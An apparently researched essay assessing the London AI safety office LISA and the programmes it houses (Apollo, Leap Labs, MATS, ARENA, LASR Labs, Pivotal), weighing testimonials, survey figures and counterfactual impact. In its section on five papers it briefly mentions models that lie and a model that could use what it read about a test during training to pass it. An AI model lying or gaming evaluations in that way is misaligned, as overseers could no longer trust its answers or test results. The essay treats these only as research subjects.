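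Apollo was therefore still in LISA's building in early 2026. By September 2026 it was offering applicants a choice between its London and San Francisco offices, but the advertisement gave no London address. The missing address doesn't show that Apollo had left the building, and it doesn't seem to have announced a move within London.

Leap's dates are less certain. Fox and colleagues listed it in the office in early 2024, and so did LISA on a strategy page that was online in April 2025. But much of that page repeated the 2024 announcement almost word for word, so its list may have been out of date. Leap's British company had its registered address in Leonard Street, a few minutes' walk from LISA, until 30 January 2026, when it moved the address to a flat in north-west London. A registered address need not be a workplace, but a company that works from a shared office has little need to register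 at a flat. LASR Labs also left Leap out of its 2026 list, so Leap had probably gone by then.

### What the office gave them

In its funding proposal on Manifund, LISA linked to the testimonials under the heading "Researchers like it at LISA" and cited them again as evidence that it could attract and keep good people. Four of the five people who wrote the member testimonials, including Hobbhahn and Rumbelow, sat on LISA's advisory board. Fox and colleagues credited everyone on that board with contributing significantly to LISA's founding and helping to write its announcement, so Hobbhahn and Rumbelow were recommending something they had helped to create.

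The most practical benefit was getting desks without signing a lease. In mid-2023 Apollo didn't know whether it would make three job offers or seven, and a commercial landlord would normally have wanted it to choose an office size and commit for several years. Rethink Priorities would presumably also have had to sign for Apollo. Leap had only four people, hardly enough to justify its own office.

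In the clearest example of hiring, Rumbelow met a former ARENA student in the office and hired them at Leap. They may have met before LISA existed. Callum McDougall wrote ARENA's testimonial for LISA before the course's third round, in January and February 2024. If Rumbelow wrote her own testimonial at about the same time, her recruit had taken one of the first two rounds. The second apparently ran before LISA opened, in offices ARENA shared with MATS scholars. Rumbelow may have counted those offices and LISA as the same place.

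McDougall also reported that people from that second round later worked at Apollo, Leap and Conjecture, among others. This suggests that putting a training course next to employers can help with recruitment, though he didn't say how many were hired or compare them with graduates who had trained elsewhere.

The two testimonials differ on referrals. Rumbelow valued them but gave no example, while Hobbhahn mentioned research collaborations but did not credit the office with introducing Apollo to officials or AI companies. He had less need of such introductions because Apollo had planned to work with both groups since its first announcement.

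Hobbhahn and Rumbelow sat on the advisory board, which gave them a say in admissions. This matters to an employer who hopes to hire or collaborate with others in the office. LISA also met the board often to hear what members needed, and cited the members' growth as one reason for moving to larger premises.

LISA also benefited from housing Apollo. It expected some funders to ask whether the government's new AI Safety Institute had made LISA redundant, and part of its answer was that Apollo was already a partner of the institute.

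### What would have happened anyway

Apollo would almost certainly have existed and done much the same research without LISA. It had eight people, a research plan and over $1.5 million before the office opened. LISA's basic budget was about $10,000 a year per desk, so eight desks would have cost roughly $80,000 a year, or about 5% of Apollo's first grant from Open Philanthropy. Apollo could have afforded an ordinary coworking space even at twice that price. It could also have joined LEAH or shared rooms with the next group of MATS scholars.

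The work that made Apollo famous doesn't seem to have depended on the office either. The summit demonstration came about two months after LISA opened. OpenAI decided who could test o1, and had more reason to consider the quality of Apollo's tests than where its staff worked. Conversations in the building and some of the collaborations Hobbhahn mentioned may have improved those tests, but outsiders can't check because he didn't say which projects the collaborations were.

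The best evidence that Apollo valued the office is that it stayed, which is more persuasive than a testimonial from LISA's first few months. Hobbhahn had written that Apollo intended to remain part of LISA even if the location changed. LISA did move, and Apollo was still sharing a building with it in February 2026, after raising money from investors. By October 2025 Apollo was offering salaries of £100,000 to £200,000 and could presumably have paid for an office anywhere in London. It may have stayed partly for convenience, because moving is disruptive, but a well-funded organization that keeps choosing the same neighbours for more than two years probably gets something from them.

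Leap had less money and fewer people than Apollo, so the office probably made more difference to it. One researcher makes up a quarter of a team of four, and an early hire can affect what a company can build. Meeting one by chance over lunch is also much cheaper than running a recruitment round. But ARENA's graduates were looking for jobs and few companies worked on interpretability, so Rumbelow and her recruit might well have found each other without sharing an office.

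Leap is harder to count as a success for AI safety. The company had changed direction by September 2024, perhaps while it was still at LISA, despite working among safety researchers. It needed customers, and scientific data offered a clearer market than checking AI models for hidden flaws. LISA may have helped Leap survive long enough to find that market, which was good for the company but not what LISA's funders were paying for.

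## MATS researchers in London

Apollo Research and Leap Labs both had founders who had been through MATS. Marius Hobbhahn, a MATS scholar in the winter of 2022–23, wrote in a testimonial for the program that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without it. He explained that founders have to know and trust each other, and that MATS had let several of them see each other's research before they had to commit. He never made such a strong claim for LISA, but MATS scholars were among the first people to work there and wrote some of the papers that LISA used in its case to funders.

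### How MATS works

Applicants to MATS choose a broad area of research, such as governance or security, and then apply to particular mentors within it. Successful applicants spend 10 to 12 weeks on a research project. According to MATS, they can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, and a research manager on the MATS staff helps them plan the work and get past obstacles. About halfway through, they write a research plan. In 2025 this had to explain which risk they were working on and how their research might reduce it. For the summer of 2026, MATS offered each participant a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, as well as housing, meals and travel. MATS used to call participants scholars and now calls them fellows.

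Almost all the scholars who stayed on in 2024 told MATS that after ten weeks they had only just built up momentum and were far from having publishable results. The extension phase gave them four more months. Their mentors saw them less often and MATS organized fewer events, so they had to manage more of their own time. Sara Price, one of these scholars, thought the extension was the most valuable part of MATS because she could explore independently and work with people who had other mentors.

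Scholars needed two things to get into the 2024 extension: their mentor's endorsement and a research plan that outside reviewers, including former scholars, thought was good. They also had to find their own funding, usually from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy, so each scholar needed a grantmaker's approval as well as MATS's. By 2026 MATS offered the extension fully funded.

### Why the extension settled in London

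The main programme took place in Berkeley, so scholars who went to London for the extension moved halfway through a project. Visas were one reason to move. In its retrospective on the 2024 extension, MATS said that scholars could get permission to do independent research in London for up to six months, while the United States typically limited foreign visitors to three.

In its call for summer 2025 applicants, MATS said that people from countries in the US visa waiver scheme could stay in the US for up to 90 days, and that the online application took about three days. People with a B-1 business visa could stay for up to 180 days, but approval could take much longer.

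A scholar who entered the US on a visa waiver and spent ten weeks in Berkeley had 20 days left for a four-month extension. A scholar with a B-1 had 110 days left, still about a week short of the 2024 extension. In London, the same scholar could start a new six-month stay.

Some scholars also had mentors who worked in Britain or a nearby time zone. MATS had traditionally held the extension in London, so most of the cohort's office users went there, which drew others who wanted to stay with their cohort.

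The visa argument has since weakened. By 2025 the extension lasted 6 to 12 months, still in London by default, so a six-month visit was long enough only for the shortest extensions. In 2026 MATS provided J-1 exchange visitor visas to foreign fellows in Berkeley but gave no visa support to those who chose London. However, it said it could probably accommodate people in London if they had trouble getting an American visa.

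### The extension of April to July 2024

The best evidence on how MATS scholars used LISA comes from the extension that ran from 1 April to 25 July 2024. Henning Bartsch, a research manager at MATS in London, was the main author of MATS's retrospective on it. Fifty scholars applied to the extension and MATS accepted 36 (72%), compared with 26 scholars in the previous extension.

MATS reported that 45% of the 36 scholars worked at LISA in London, 11% at FAR Labs in Berkeley and 45% remotely, which is 16, four and 16 people respectively. The remote scholars could have joined a hub of AI safety researchers, but mostly gave visas and personal circumstances as their reasons for not doing so. Some were already in the United States but preferred not to work in the Berkeley office, and gave no reason beyond personal preference. A few remote scholars had access to other coworking spaces.

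Some scholars who signed up for LISA didn't use it much. MATS found that 58% of the London scholars worked there regularly, 25% came less often, and 17% came rarely or never. Those percentages fit a group of 12 people, split seven, three and two, which would mean that about four of the 16 didn't answer.

Each scholar received an individual invoice for using LISA, which MATS said created extra administration for everyone. This invoicing also helps explain the anonymous scholar's complaint about high fees, since someone living on a personal grant notices the price of a desk more than an employee does, and may decide to work at home.

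Scholars at LISA had more events to attend than those working remotely. The MATS team in London started a series of short talks on Tuesdays, which LISA later took over. LISA also held longer talks on Thursdays with speakers from Apollo, BlueDot Impact and elsewhere. MATS also took the cohort to Google DeepMind's London offices, where scholars pitched their projects to safety researchers. Two research managers in London met scholars weekly and helped them with conference papers.

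Some scholars still felt more isolated than they had during the main programme. Past scholars advised new ones to seek people out at the hub, even if that meant "awkwardly walking up to them". In one case, a group of scholars extended a former scholar's research without at first knowing about that person. MATS thought an early introduction could have saved the group several weeks, though it did not say where they were working.

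### What the 2024 scholars did next

MATS collected its figures in two surveys. Sixteen scholars, most of them at LISA, described their career plans near the end of the extension, and eighteen answered a follow-up about five months after it ended.

About 75% of scholars published their research, whether as a paper, a blog post or code. MATS wrote in the summary of its retrospective that 57% of those who published something had work accepted at a conference, but in the body that 57% of the whole cohort had published a peer-reviewed paper. If the percentages cover all 36 scholars, the first version gives about 15 people and the second about 20, but MATS doesn't say how many scholars it had publication data for. Either would be a respectable result for new researchers after a few months of work.

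Roughly a third of the scholars thought they had produced less than they set out to, a third thought they had met their goals, and a third thought they had exceeded them. All the scholars worked full time on their projects, and none dropped out.

In the follow-up, 61% of respondents (11 of 18) were working full time on AI safety, 22% were doing some work related to it and 17% had not found employment. The other 18 scholars in the cohort did not reply, so the share of the whole cohort in full-time safety work could be anywhere from 31% (11 of 36), if none of them had such work, to 81% (29 of 36), if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely. If those who didn't reply were half as likely as those who did to have such work, the share would be about 46%, which means most scholars would not have gone into full-time safety work.

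The missing answers could move the figure either way. Unemployed people may not want to tell a programme that it didn't work out for them, but people with demanding new jobs may also ignore a survey.

MATS also gave two figures for jobs at established organizations. In the summary, 6% of respondents (one person) were working at "technical safety orgs", while in the main text about 17% (three people) had found work at established organizations. The other two may have joined organizations that MATS did not count as technical or as focused on safety. The higher figure is consistent with the total of 18 respondents, made up of six independent researchers, four PhD students, three people at established organizations, one founder, one person gaining skills in industry and three unemployed people. The founder had helped start Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools.

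Even on the higher figure, at least seven of the 11 people in full-time safety work must have been independent researchers or PhD students. Independent research and PhDs are useful, and a PhD is a paid position in many countries. But LISA had argued that good people were finishing MATS and then failing to find safety jobs, and this was still largely true several months after an extension held partly at LISA.

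Most of the scholars had hoped to work at a frontier lab, one of the companies that build the most advanced AI models. MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do this and succeeded. One person did join such a company, but in a technical job unrelated to safety. At least 60% of those who described their plans were worried about their technical readiness, and some mentioned that leading labs asked for three to five years of engineering experience. Working near other researchers does little to make up for a lack of that experience. Between 30% and 50% raised concerns about visas or location, including the shortage of jobs outside the Bay Area.

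The retrospective could have assessed the value of an office by comparing the 16 MATS scholars at LISA with the 16 who worked remotely in the same months with the same kind of support. MATS did not publish the two groups' results separately. The comparison would have been imperfect, because people who stay away for family or visa reasons may differ from those who come, but it would have been better evidence than asking people in the office whether they liked it.

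MATS now describes the extension more confidently. Its *Program Manager* (2026), a job advertisement, says that fellows typically finish with at least one publication at a major machine-learning conference and their next career step secured. Results may well have improved, because the extension has become longer and better funded since 2024, but MATS was recruiting and had a reason to describe the typical fellow generously.

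### The five papers

The five papers in LISA's funding proposal came out before the 2024 extension. LISA said their authors were "primarily working from the LISA offices".

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* came from Hoagy Cunningham's project with Lee Sharkey. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct a language model's internal activity from a long list of features, using only a few at a time. According to the abstract, which MATS reproduces on its homepage, these features were easier to interpret than those found by other methods and helped the researchers pinpoint what caused the model's behaviour on a simple language task.

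*Copy Suppression* explained one attention head, a component that moves information between words, in the small language model GPT-2. When earlier parts of the model predicted a word that had already appeared in the text, this head made that word less likely. The researchers attributed about 77% of the head's effect to this behaviour.

*The Reversal Curse* describes models' failure to learn "B is A" from "A is B". It also tested GPT-4 on celebrities and their parents. The model could usually name Tom Cruise's mother, but was much worse at naming her son when given her name. In *Taken out of context*, many of the same researchers trained models on descriptions of imaginary chatbots, such as one that answers in German, and found that the models could then behave like those chatbots without having seen any examples. This matters for safety because a model might read about a test during training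 and later use what it read to pass.

*How to Catch an AI Liar* described a lie detector that needs no access to a model's internal computations. After a suspected lie, the user asks the model a fixed set of unrelated yes-or-no questions, and a simple statistical classifier predicts from the answers whether the model lied. The detector worked on some models and kinds of lie that the researchers had not used to build it.

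Sparse autoencoders had the largest influence on later research. Cunningham told LISA that Anthropic had cited his group's interim posts heavily and that the approach had become a core focus of its interpretability team. In May 2024 Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to extract millions of features from its commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. In March 2025, however, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simpler classifiers were better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests, and it made sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

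Neel Nanda, who led that team, also supervised MATS fellows. For the 2026 programme, MATS described his approach as using whatever tool suits the problem, including simply reading a model's written reasoning. Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote *Copy Suppression*, also became a mentor, and his fellows test interpretability methods against simpler alternatives. The original paper was an important step, but researchers are now less sure how useful its method is for safety.

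### How much of that work happened at LISA

LISA opened in September 2023 but doesn't seem to have published the exact day. The table below counts from 1 September, so it shows the longest time each paper's authors could have spent there before posting it.

| Paper | First posted in 2023 | Longest possible time at LISA |
|---|---|---|
| *Taken out of context* | 1 September | None |
| *Sparse Autoencoders* | 15 September | 2 weeks |
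| *The Reversal Curse* | 21 September | Just under 3 weeks |
| *How to Catch an AI Liar* | 26 September | About 3½ weeks |
| *Copy Suppression* | 6 October | 5 weeks |

Papers like these usually take months. Cunningham described his as the result of "a very productive summer", which ended before LISA opened. Even if *Copy Suppression* took only four months, less than a third of the work could have happened at LISA. For the other four papers, the office can have provided little more than a place to finish writing.

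LISA probably didn't intend to mislead anyone. People in London also used its name for the earlier MATS workspace. Cunningham called the Moorgate office "the previous version of LISA", and Rusheb Shah of Apollo wrote that he had attended ARENA at "the LISA office in moorgate". Some of the same people ran both, so they would naturally have thought of the two as one project. But the proposal included the papers in the same list as the statement that LISA had been open since September, so a donor could easily have credited the new office with all five.

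The claim also applied to only some of the authors. *The Reversal Curse* had seven authors, with affiliations in Britain and the United States, and one worked at Apollo. Apollo, MATS and LISA could each reasonably mention such a paper, which adds to the risk of double counting.

LISA's contribution would have come after the researchers first posted their papers. Three of them, on sparse autoencoders, the reversal curse and lie detection, appeared at a major machine-learning conference the following May, so the researchers may have revised them at LISA during the autumn.

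Two MATS scholars credited LISA for some of their later work. Simon Lermen wrote that he had published one paper and worked on another significant project while he was there. The anonymous scholar who complained about the fees had a paper accepted at a workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and was making progress on a larger project. Both did all of this work with other people at LISA.

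### What mentors and visitors said

Nanda gave LISA a testimonial about *Copy Suppression*. He wrote that two of his MATS scholars, Conmy and Callum McDougall, had used LISA as their office and done "fantastic work", that their paper was a valuable contribution to interpretability, and that he was glad LISA had existed to host them. Nanda knows the subject well, but he was praising his own scholars and a paper he had co-written. He didn't say that they would have done worse elsewhere, and the dates suggest that he too was using "LISA" to include Moorgate.

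Joseph Miller of FAR AI gave a more specific account of how the office could help a visitor. He was doing follow-up work on one of Conmy's papers and could ask Conmy questions directly. He also talked to Cunningham about autoencoders. A conversation lets a researcher ask about things the author never wrote down, though Miller might have got some of the same answers by email.

Lewis Hammond, research director of the Cooperative AI Foundation, thought that London needed a shared space for safety researchers and that LISA was the only real candidate. He hoped researchers of any affiliation could use it easily. He wanted LISA to succeed, though, and gave no example of what it had achieved.

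McDougall, who was also running ARENA, made the boldest claim. He and Cunningham had prepared together for interviews at Anthropic, and both received offers. McDougall told LISA he was confident that he would not have received his without the office and its community. Cunningham had been more cautious about his own chances. McDougall had already done research with Nanda and built a training course, so Anthropic had good reasons to hire him anyway. But practising with someone who is preparing for the same interview is a real advantage, and sharing an office makes it easier to arrange.

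Henry Sleight made a similar claim for MATS as a whole, writing in LISA's member testimonials that the extension before the 2024 one "would not have been possible without LISA". But Sleight was on LISA's advisory board, and MATS had already housed scholars in London before LISA opened. Without LISA, MATS would probably have needed to rent rooms again or let more people work remotely. That would have been a burden because, according to Sleight, MATS had only one staff member in London at the time.

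### MATS gets its own London office

The summer 2026 MATS programme had places for 120 fellows and 100 mentors, its most ever. The main programme now runs in London as well as Berkeley. MATS did not publish the number of fellows in London, but it said most would be in Berkeley, which implies fewer than 60 in London. Fellows who choose London typically want to be near their mentor or prefer to work in Britain rather than the United States.

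In 2026 MATS also moved to three programmes a year. The first autumn programme began on 28 September and is based mainly in the same two cities. MATS told applicants that some mentors' groups would work from London. Extension cohorts have reached 70 to 80 fellows, about twice as many as in 2024. Fellows on the extension now work in London, in Berkeley or remotely, although MATS still called it "London-based" on its homepage in 2026.

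The London staff has also grown. By the summer of 2026 or soon after, MATS listed at least 13 staff in London or at its British branch, eight of them research managers. One research manager, Zohreh, had been chief science officer at Leap Labs. MATS also held its first London symposium in 2026.

MATS's London office is now on Central Street, about fifteen minutes' walk from LISA, which is at Holywell Row on the other side of Old Street station. *Community Manager (London)* (2026), a MATS job advertisement updated in April, says the successful applicant would spend most of their time at "our Central Street, London office". A second advertisement, *Office Manager (London)* (2026), names Fora, not LISA, as the provider of MATS's coworking space. The office manager would handle MATS's relationship with Fora and look after key cards, meeting rooms and catering.

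MATS doesn't appear to have announced the move. In April 2025, LISA's strategy page still listed MATS among the programmes in its building, although parts of the page may have been out of date. MATS therefore probably moved between early 2025 and April 2026. LASR Labs left MATS out when it described the people at LISA to applicants for its summer 2026 programme. Some fellows may still use LISA, since MATS offers its staff access to unnamed "partnered office spaces", but MATS no longer depends on LISA for desks.

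MATS's size alone could explain why it left. If 45% of a modern extension cohort chose London, as in 2024, that would be 32 to 36 people. With 13 staff, MATS would need up to 49 desks, even without anyone from the main programme. That is about 40% of the 120 places LISA had planned, whereas the 16 London scholars of 2024 would have filled 13%. LISA would have had to turn away other groups and would then have depended on MATS for much of its fee income.

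LISA and MATS are still closely linked through Ryan Kidd and his fellow LISA trustee Connor Campbell, whom MATS lists as a board member. Campbell also chairs the board of BlueDot Impact. MATS no longer seems to be a major customer of LISA, so Kidd's conflict of interest over fees is probably smaller than it was. But the two offices could now compete for funding and new programmes, and both men would have an interest in the outcome.

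At LISA, MATS fellows had lunch with people from Apollo and other organizations who might hire them or work with them. In their own office at Central Street, they can meet many more fellows, but meeting people from elsewhere takes more planning. MATS made it part of the community manager's job to build closer relationships with other organizations and help fellows collaborate with them.

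## ARENA, LASR Labs and Pivotal

MATS now has its own London office, but three other training programmes still bring cohorts to LISA. ARENA teaches machine-learning engineering, LASR Labs puts people into teams to write a paper, and Pivotal gives each fellow a mentor for a research project.

| | ARENA | LASR Labs | Pivotal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 5 weeks, the first optional | 13 weeks | 9 weeks |
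| People per cohort | 26 | 12 to 16 | About 25 |
| Applicants | 571 | Not stated | Roughly 800, going by the acceptance rate |
| Share accepted | 5% or 6% | Not stated | About 3% |
| Support | Travel, food and housing | £15,000, flights and food | £6,000 or £8,000, travel, weekday meals and up to £2,000 for housing |
| What people leave with | Engineering skills and a one-week project | A submitted paper | Usually a paper or policy brief |

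### ARENA

Callum McDougall founded ARENA, and Coefficient Giving funds it. James Hindmarch and Joly Scriven led its eighth course, from 25 May to 26 June 2026. The course received 571 applications, about 200 more than the seventh, which began in January. Selection involved a form, a coding test and an interview. In its report on the course, ARENA gives the number of offers as 30 in one place and 35 in another. Eight people with offers could not come and 27 started, which fits the higher figure. One left partway through.

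In the optional first week, participants revise the basics of neural networks. In the second week, they build a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, and learn interpretability methods such as sparse autoencoders. The third week covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and the fourth covers evaluations. The last week is for a project and career advice. Participants attend morning lectures and program in pairs, with help from teaching assistants. They fill in a two-minute form every day, and an algorithm uses their answers to match them with people they work well with.

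ARENA judges each course on whether it finds good participants, improves their skills, introduces them to the AI safety community and speeds up their move into the field. Its main evidence is two surveys, one before the first day and one on the last, in which participants rate themselves out of 10.

| Average self-rating, before and after | January–February 2026 (29 people) | May–June 2026 (26 people) |
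|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 3.7 to 7.0 | 3.7 to 6.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.0 to 7.0 | 3.0 to 6.0 |
| Evaluations | 4.5 to 7.9 | 3.7 to 7.3 |

Participants almost certainly learned a lot, but these numbers are a poor measure of how much. ARENA tested applicants' coding before admitting them, but relied on participants' own ratings to judge their progress. The May–June cohort came from a larger pool and had more people with or working towards PhDs, yet rated themselves lower at the start in two of the three subjects. ARENA thought that doctoral students from other fields were more aware of what they didn't know, which would mean that the ratings partly reflect modesty.

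ARENA tried to check for this by asking participants at the end how accurate their first ratings had been. In the May–June cohort, most thought their ratings had been about right, but a significant minority thought they had underestimated themselves, which would make the gains look too large. After the earlier course, ARENA found that roughly equal numbers had rated themselves too high, too low and correctly.

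Participants in the later course guessed that learning the four weeks of taught material on their own would have taken them 9.6 weeks. Reinforcement learning accounted for 3.3 of those weeks and evaluations for only 1.3. One participant said the main benefit was having the structure and motivation to do it at all, rather than speed. The course may therefore save a disciplined person five or six weeks, and do much more for someone who would otherwise have given up.

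ARENA's job figures are less impressive than they first appear. Six of the 26 had full-time safety jobs starting within four months, but all six had secured them before the course began. Another six were in hiring processes, two of which came about through ARENA or LISA. ARENA called these two "counterfactual placements", although neither person had a job yet. After the January–February course, four of the 29 were in hiring processes, one of them because of ARENA, and nobody reported a new full-time job. The last day of a five-week course is too early to measure new jobs, and a survey a year later would be more useful.

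### LASR Labs

Arcadia Impact, which also ran the LEAH coworking space, runs LASR Labs. Open Philanthropy's *LASR Labs Fellowship Program* records a grant of £230,010. In its call for the January to April 2027 cohort, LASR Labs said that past participants had ranged from undergraduates to engineers with ten years at Google. It offered £15,000 for living costs, up from £11,000 for the summer 2026 cohort.

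Participants spend the first week studying a handful of possible projects and arguing about how useful each would be. LASR Labs does this because equally well-executed projects can differ enormously in importance, which is hard to judge in advance. Participants then say which projects they prefer, and LASR Labs puts them into teams of three or four. Each team has twelve weeks to do the research, write the paper and submit it. An experienced researcher, often from Google DeepMind, Apollo, a university or the government's AI Security Institute (AISI), supervises the team, while LASR Labs manages the project and provides workshops and career coaching.

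The papers are the best evidence that the programme works, because outside reviewers judged them. LASR Labs says that four of its five groups in 2023 got papers into workshops or ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, and that NeurIPS workshops accepted all five papers from 2024. Workshops are usually easier to get into than the main conference. In its summer 2026 call, LASR Labs reported that NeurIPS had accepted 50% of the papers from its spring 2025 cohort.

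LASR Labs didn't say how many papers that was. Its later call mentions three papers at the main NeurIPS conference in 2025, so the cohort may have written six. But six teams would need at least 18 people, and Laura Thomas-Walters's 2026 audit of 17 programmes, *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, puts a LASR cohort at 12 to 16. The figure could therefore also be two papers out of four.

NeurIPS normally accepts about a quarter of submissions, so half is a good result for teams that include people new to the field, but the sample is very small. If each paper had a one-in-four chance, at least half would get in about 26% of the time with four papers and 17% of the time with six.

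LASR Labs says that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, at employers including AISI, Apollo and Coefficient Giving. The figure is hard to interpret because LASR Labs doesn't say how many alumni it counted, when it counted them or what qualifies as work in these fields. It has used the same figure since at least September 2025, although more people have finished the programme in that time.

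In the September 2025 call, LASR Labs followed the 90% with a statement that "many more" alumni were still working with their supervisors or doing safety research in PhD programmes. LASR Labs had probably trained between 40 and 65 people by then, so only four to six could have been outside the 90%. It seems more likely that the 90% already included the PhD students and the people still working with supervisors, and that "many more" was left over from an earlier advertisement that gave no percentage. LASR Labs changed the wording to "many" in the 2026 calls. If the 90% did include both groups, it could well be true, but it would cover a good deal besides salaried jobs.

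### Pivotal

Pivotal, formerly the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative, based its first fellowship under the new name at LISA. The fellowship offered a stipend of £5,000, and Pivotal (2024) reported 15 fellows that year. It covers technical safety and governance.

Pivotal's summer 2026 cohort ran from 29 June to 28 August. Häberli, Tilman and colleagues (2026) told applicants in *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)* that they would meet both an outside mentor and a research manager every week, much as MATS fellows do.

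Pivotal used to choose fellows based on their own research proposals and then help them find mentors. In *My reflections on doing a research fellowship*, a former fellow with a legal background describes working with a research manager between the offer in December and the start in February to choose a direction within liability law for AI companies and find a suitable mentor. In 2025 Pivotal reversed the order, and people now apply to particular mentors. This should save time at the start of a nine-week project, but it probably makes things harder for someone with a good idea outside the listed mentors' areas.

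Fellows with strong projects can get up to six more months of funding, mentoring and desk space. According to a listing by Harvard's careers office, 70% of those who applied for an extension in the summer 2025 cohort received one. Häberli and colleagues put the figure at about 90% for the next cohort. Neither source gave the number of applicants. A full extension brings Pivotal's support to about eight months in all, so a count of alumni working in AI safety during that period will include some people Pivotal still pays.

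Häberli and colleagues reported 129 alumni from seven cohorts and named about ten places where alumni had gone, including AISI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic's own fellowship. They didn't say what share had found jobs. The first three cohorts came before the change of name, and apparently before the fellowship moved to LISA, so LISA probably didn't host all 129. Fellows rated the programme 8.8 out of 10, but Häberli and colleagues warned that such scores are easy to game and are not the same as research impact.

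### At the office

All three programmes are full time and in person, and their dates fit together closely. ARENA's seventh course ended on Friday 6 February 2026, and Pivotal's fellows arrived on Monday 9 February. The same happened at the end of June. This keeps desks full, but ARENA's participants and Pivotal's new fellows mostly miss each other. When ARENA participants said they enjoyed meeting people from other fellowships, they probably meant LASR teams or fellows on extensions. Pivotal's summer fellows overlapped with LASR Labs for nearly six weeks.

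The 26 people on the May–June course rated the value of being at LISA 9.4 out of 10 on average. Twenty-one of them gave it a 10, so the other five must have averaged about 7. The January–February cohort's average was 9.9. But ARENA asked about being at LISA in person, so a participant who just dislikes online courses would also have given it a 10.

Participants repeatedly said that they learned most about the wider field over shared lunches and dinners. LISA's September 2025 offer to programmes didn't mention these meals, so the programmes may now pay for them. ARENA also brought in at least two speakers a week. Marius Hobbhahn spoke at both courses, and staff from AISI and MATS gave careers talks. Arcadia Impact, the organization behind LASR Labs, also sent a speaker to each course.

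Three of the 55 people on the two courses (about 5%) said after five weeks that a hiring process had begun because they were at ARENA or LISA. This is firmer evidence than the testimonials because ARENA asked everyone, but it doesn't show how much was due to the office rather than the course.

The office may be getting too full. Four people on the May–June course said congestion had affected their concentration, and some mentioned talks held right next to the main working area. Others liked the bustle. Pivotal is starting a biodefence fellowship at LISA for at least 20 people, which will make the office more crowded if it overlaps with the other cohorts.

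### People who count twice

ARENA, LASR Labs and Pivotal suit people at different stages, so one person can do more than one of them. Someone could learn to run experiments at ARENA and then apply to LASR Labs, which asks for engineering experience. The dates don't always allow people to finish one programme before applying to the next. Applicants to Pivotal's summer 2026 fellowship had their decisions by 22 May, three days before ARENA's course began, so anyone who went straight from ARENA to Pivotal already had their Pivotal place when they started ARENA.

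Eight of the 26 people on that ARENA course came from AI safety work or fellowships, and ARENA included people who had recently finished another programme in that group. If they get jobs, both programmes can list them. Pivotal quotes a former fellow who said that being at LISA puts people "on the radar of leading organizations". The former fellow was about to become a Winter Fellow at GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, so Pivotal, GovAI and LISA could all count that person. Pivotal and LISA could also both count Catalyze Impact, which Pivotal's alumni helped found and LISA later housed.

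The best figures on overlap between fellowships come from Chris Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which examined more than 600 profiles of participants and alumni from nine fellowships. About a fifth had done at least one other fellowship, including 17 of the 67 from Pivotal. Clay also found seven people who had done both MATS and ARENA, and four who had done both GovAI's fellowship and Pivotal's. LASR Labs and ARENA were not among the nine, so their overlap rates are unknown.

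Clay thought it inefficient that more than 10% of fellows went on to another fellowship. A reader replied that some people might need six months rather than three to change careers, in which case two fellowships are a sensible way to pay for it. When someone does two fellowships, both programmes may well have helped, but only one person has entered the field.

### Selection

All these programmes choose people who are already likely to work in AI safety. ARENA selects for technical ability and for the likelihood that someone will pursue safety rather than general AI development. LASR Labs looks for people who hope to join a technical safety team within a year. Alumni selected this way could have impressive careers even if the programme taught them nothing. A programme could also count jobs that participants had secured before it began, as ARENA's participants had in six cases.

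In Clay's data, about 80% of alumni from nine fellowships were still working in AI safety, by a quick and partly subjective count. LASR Labs' 90% may therefore be only a little above the usual rate for such programmes. Both figures could reflect good training, but they could also be high because the people who compete for these places are determined to work in the field.

Thomas-Walters included ARENA and LASR Labs in her audit, but not Pivotal. None of the 17 programmes had published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants or any other group. She also noticed that programmes tended to make their strongest claims in their weakest documents. LASR Labs had put its 90% figure only in recruitment posts and had published no impact report, while ARENA had published reports with more modest figures and some account of their limits. In reply, Ryan Kidd of MATS said that Coefficient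 Giving had studied his programme in detail without publishing the results, and he expected it had done the same for its other large grantees. Funders may therefore know more than the public, but outsiders cannot check their work.

### What a fair comparison would need

The obvious comparison group for participants is applicants who almost got in. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* calls them "near misses", people who would have been a good fit if the programme had had room. Their prospects should be close to those of the last few people admitted. Thomas-Walters cites an exercise in which a senior researcher looked back at early ratings of 60 junior researchers. One of the two who did best was initially rated "below average", so the ranking of applicants near the cut-off probably means little.

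She proposes using scores that programmes already hold. A programme would decide what counts as success, such as full-time work in AI safety eighteen months after the admission decision. It would then take the applicants just above and just below the cut-off and look up what they were doing at that point. Much of this is public on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings, so the study wouldn't depend on unsuccessful applicants answering a survey. The programme would need applicants' consent or another lawful basis for using their scores. Ideally, someone who doesn't know who got in would code the outcomes.

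One cohort is too small for this comparison. Suppose 60% of ARENA's 26 graduates and 45% of 26 applicants who narrowly missed a place were in safety jobs after eighteen months. The difference of 15 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 27 points, so it could easily be due to chance. With ten such cohorts, the margin would fall to under nine points. Programmes would therefore have to pool their results or wait several years.

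Another objection is that even a large comparison at the cut-off would measure only what a programme does for its weakest entrants, while a few exceptional people may account for most of its value. Thomas-Walters answered that exceptional people are also the most likely to succeed without help. That is plausible, but a comparison of borderline applicants can't test it. Pivotal would be hard to study this way because people apply to individual mentors, so it has many small cut-offs instead of one.

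Applicants who narrowly miss a place can also get into another programme. Someone whom ARENA rejects may join Pivotal a month later and work in the same building. The study would then measure ARENA's advantage over the next-best programme. That would help a funder decide whether to support ARENA in particular, but it would understate what the programmes achieve together.

None of the three appears to have tried such a comparison. The closest example Thomas-Walters found was a 2024 study by Fodor and Tidmarsh, which compared how people who had attended effective altruism conferences and people who had not changed over time. ML4Good, which runs AI safety training courses, responded to her audit by publishing its own impact assessment and said it would aim to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

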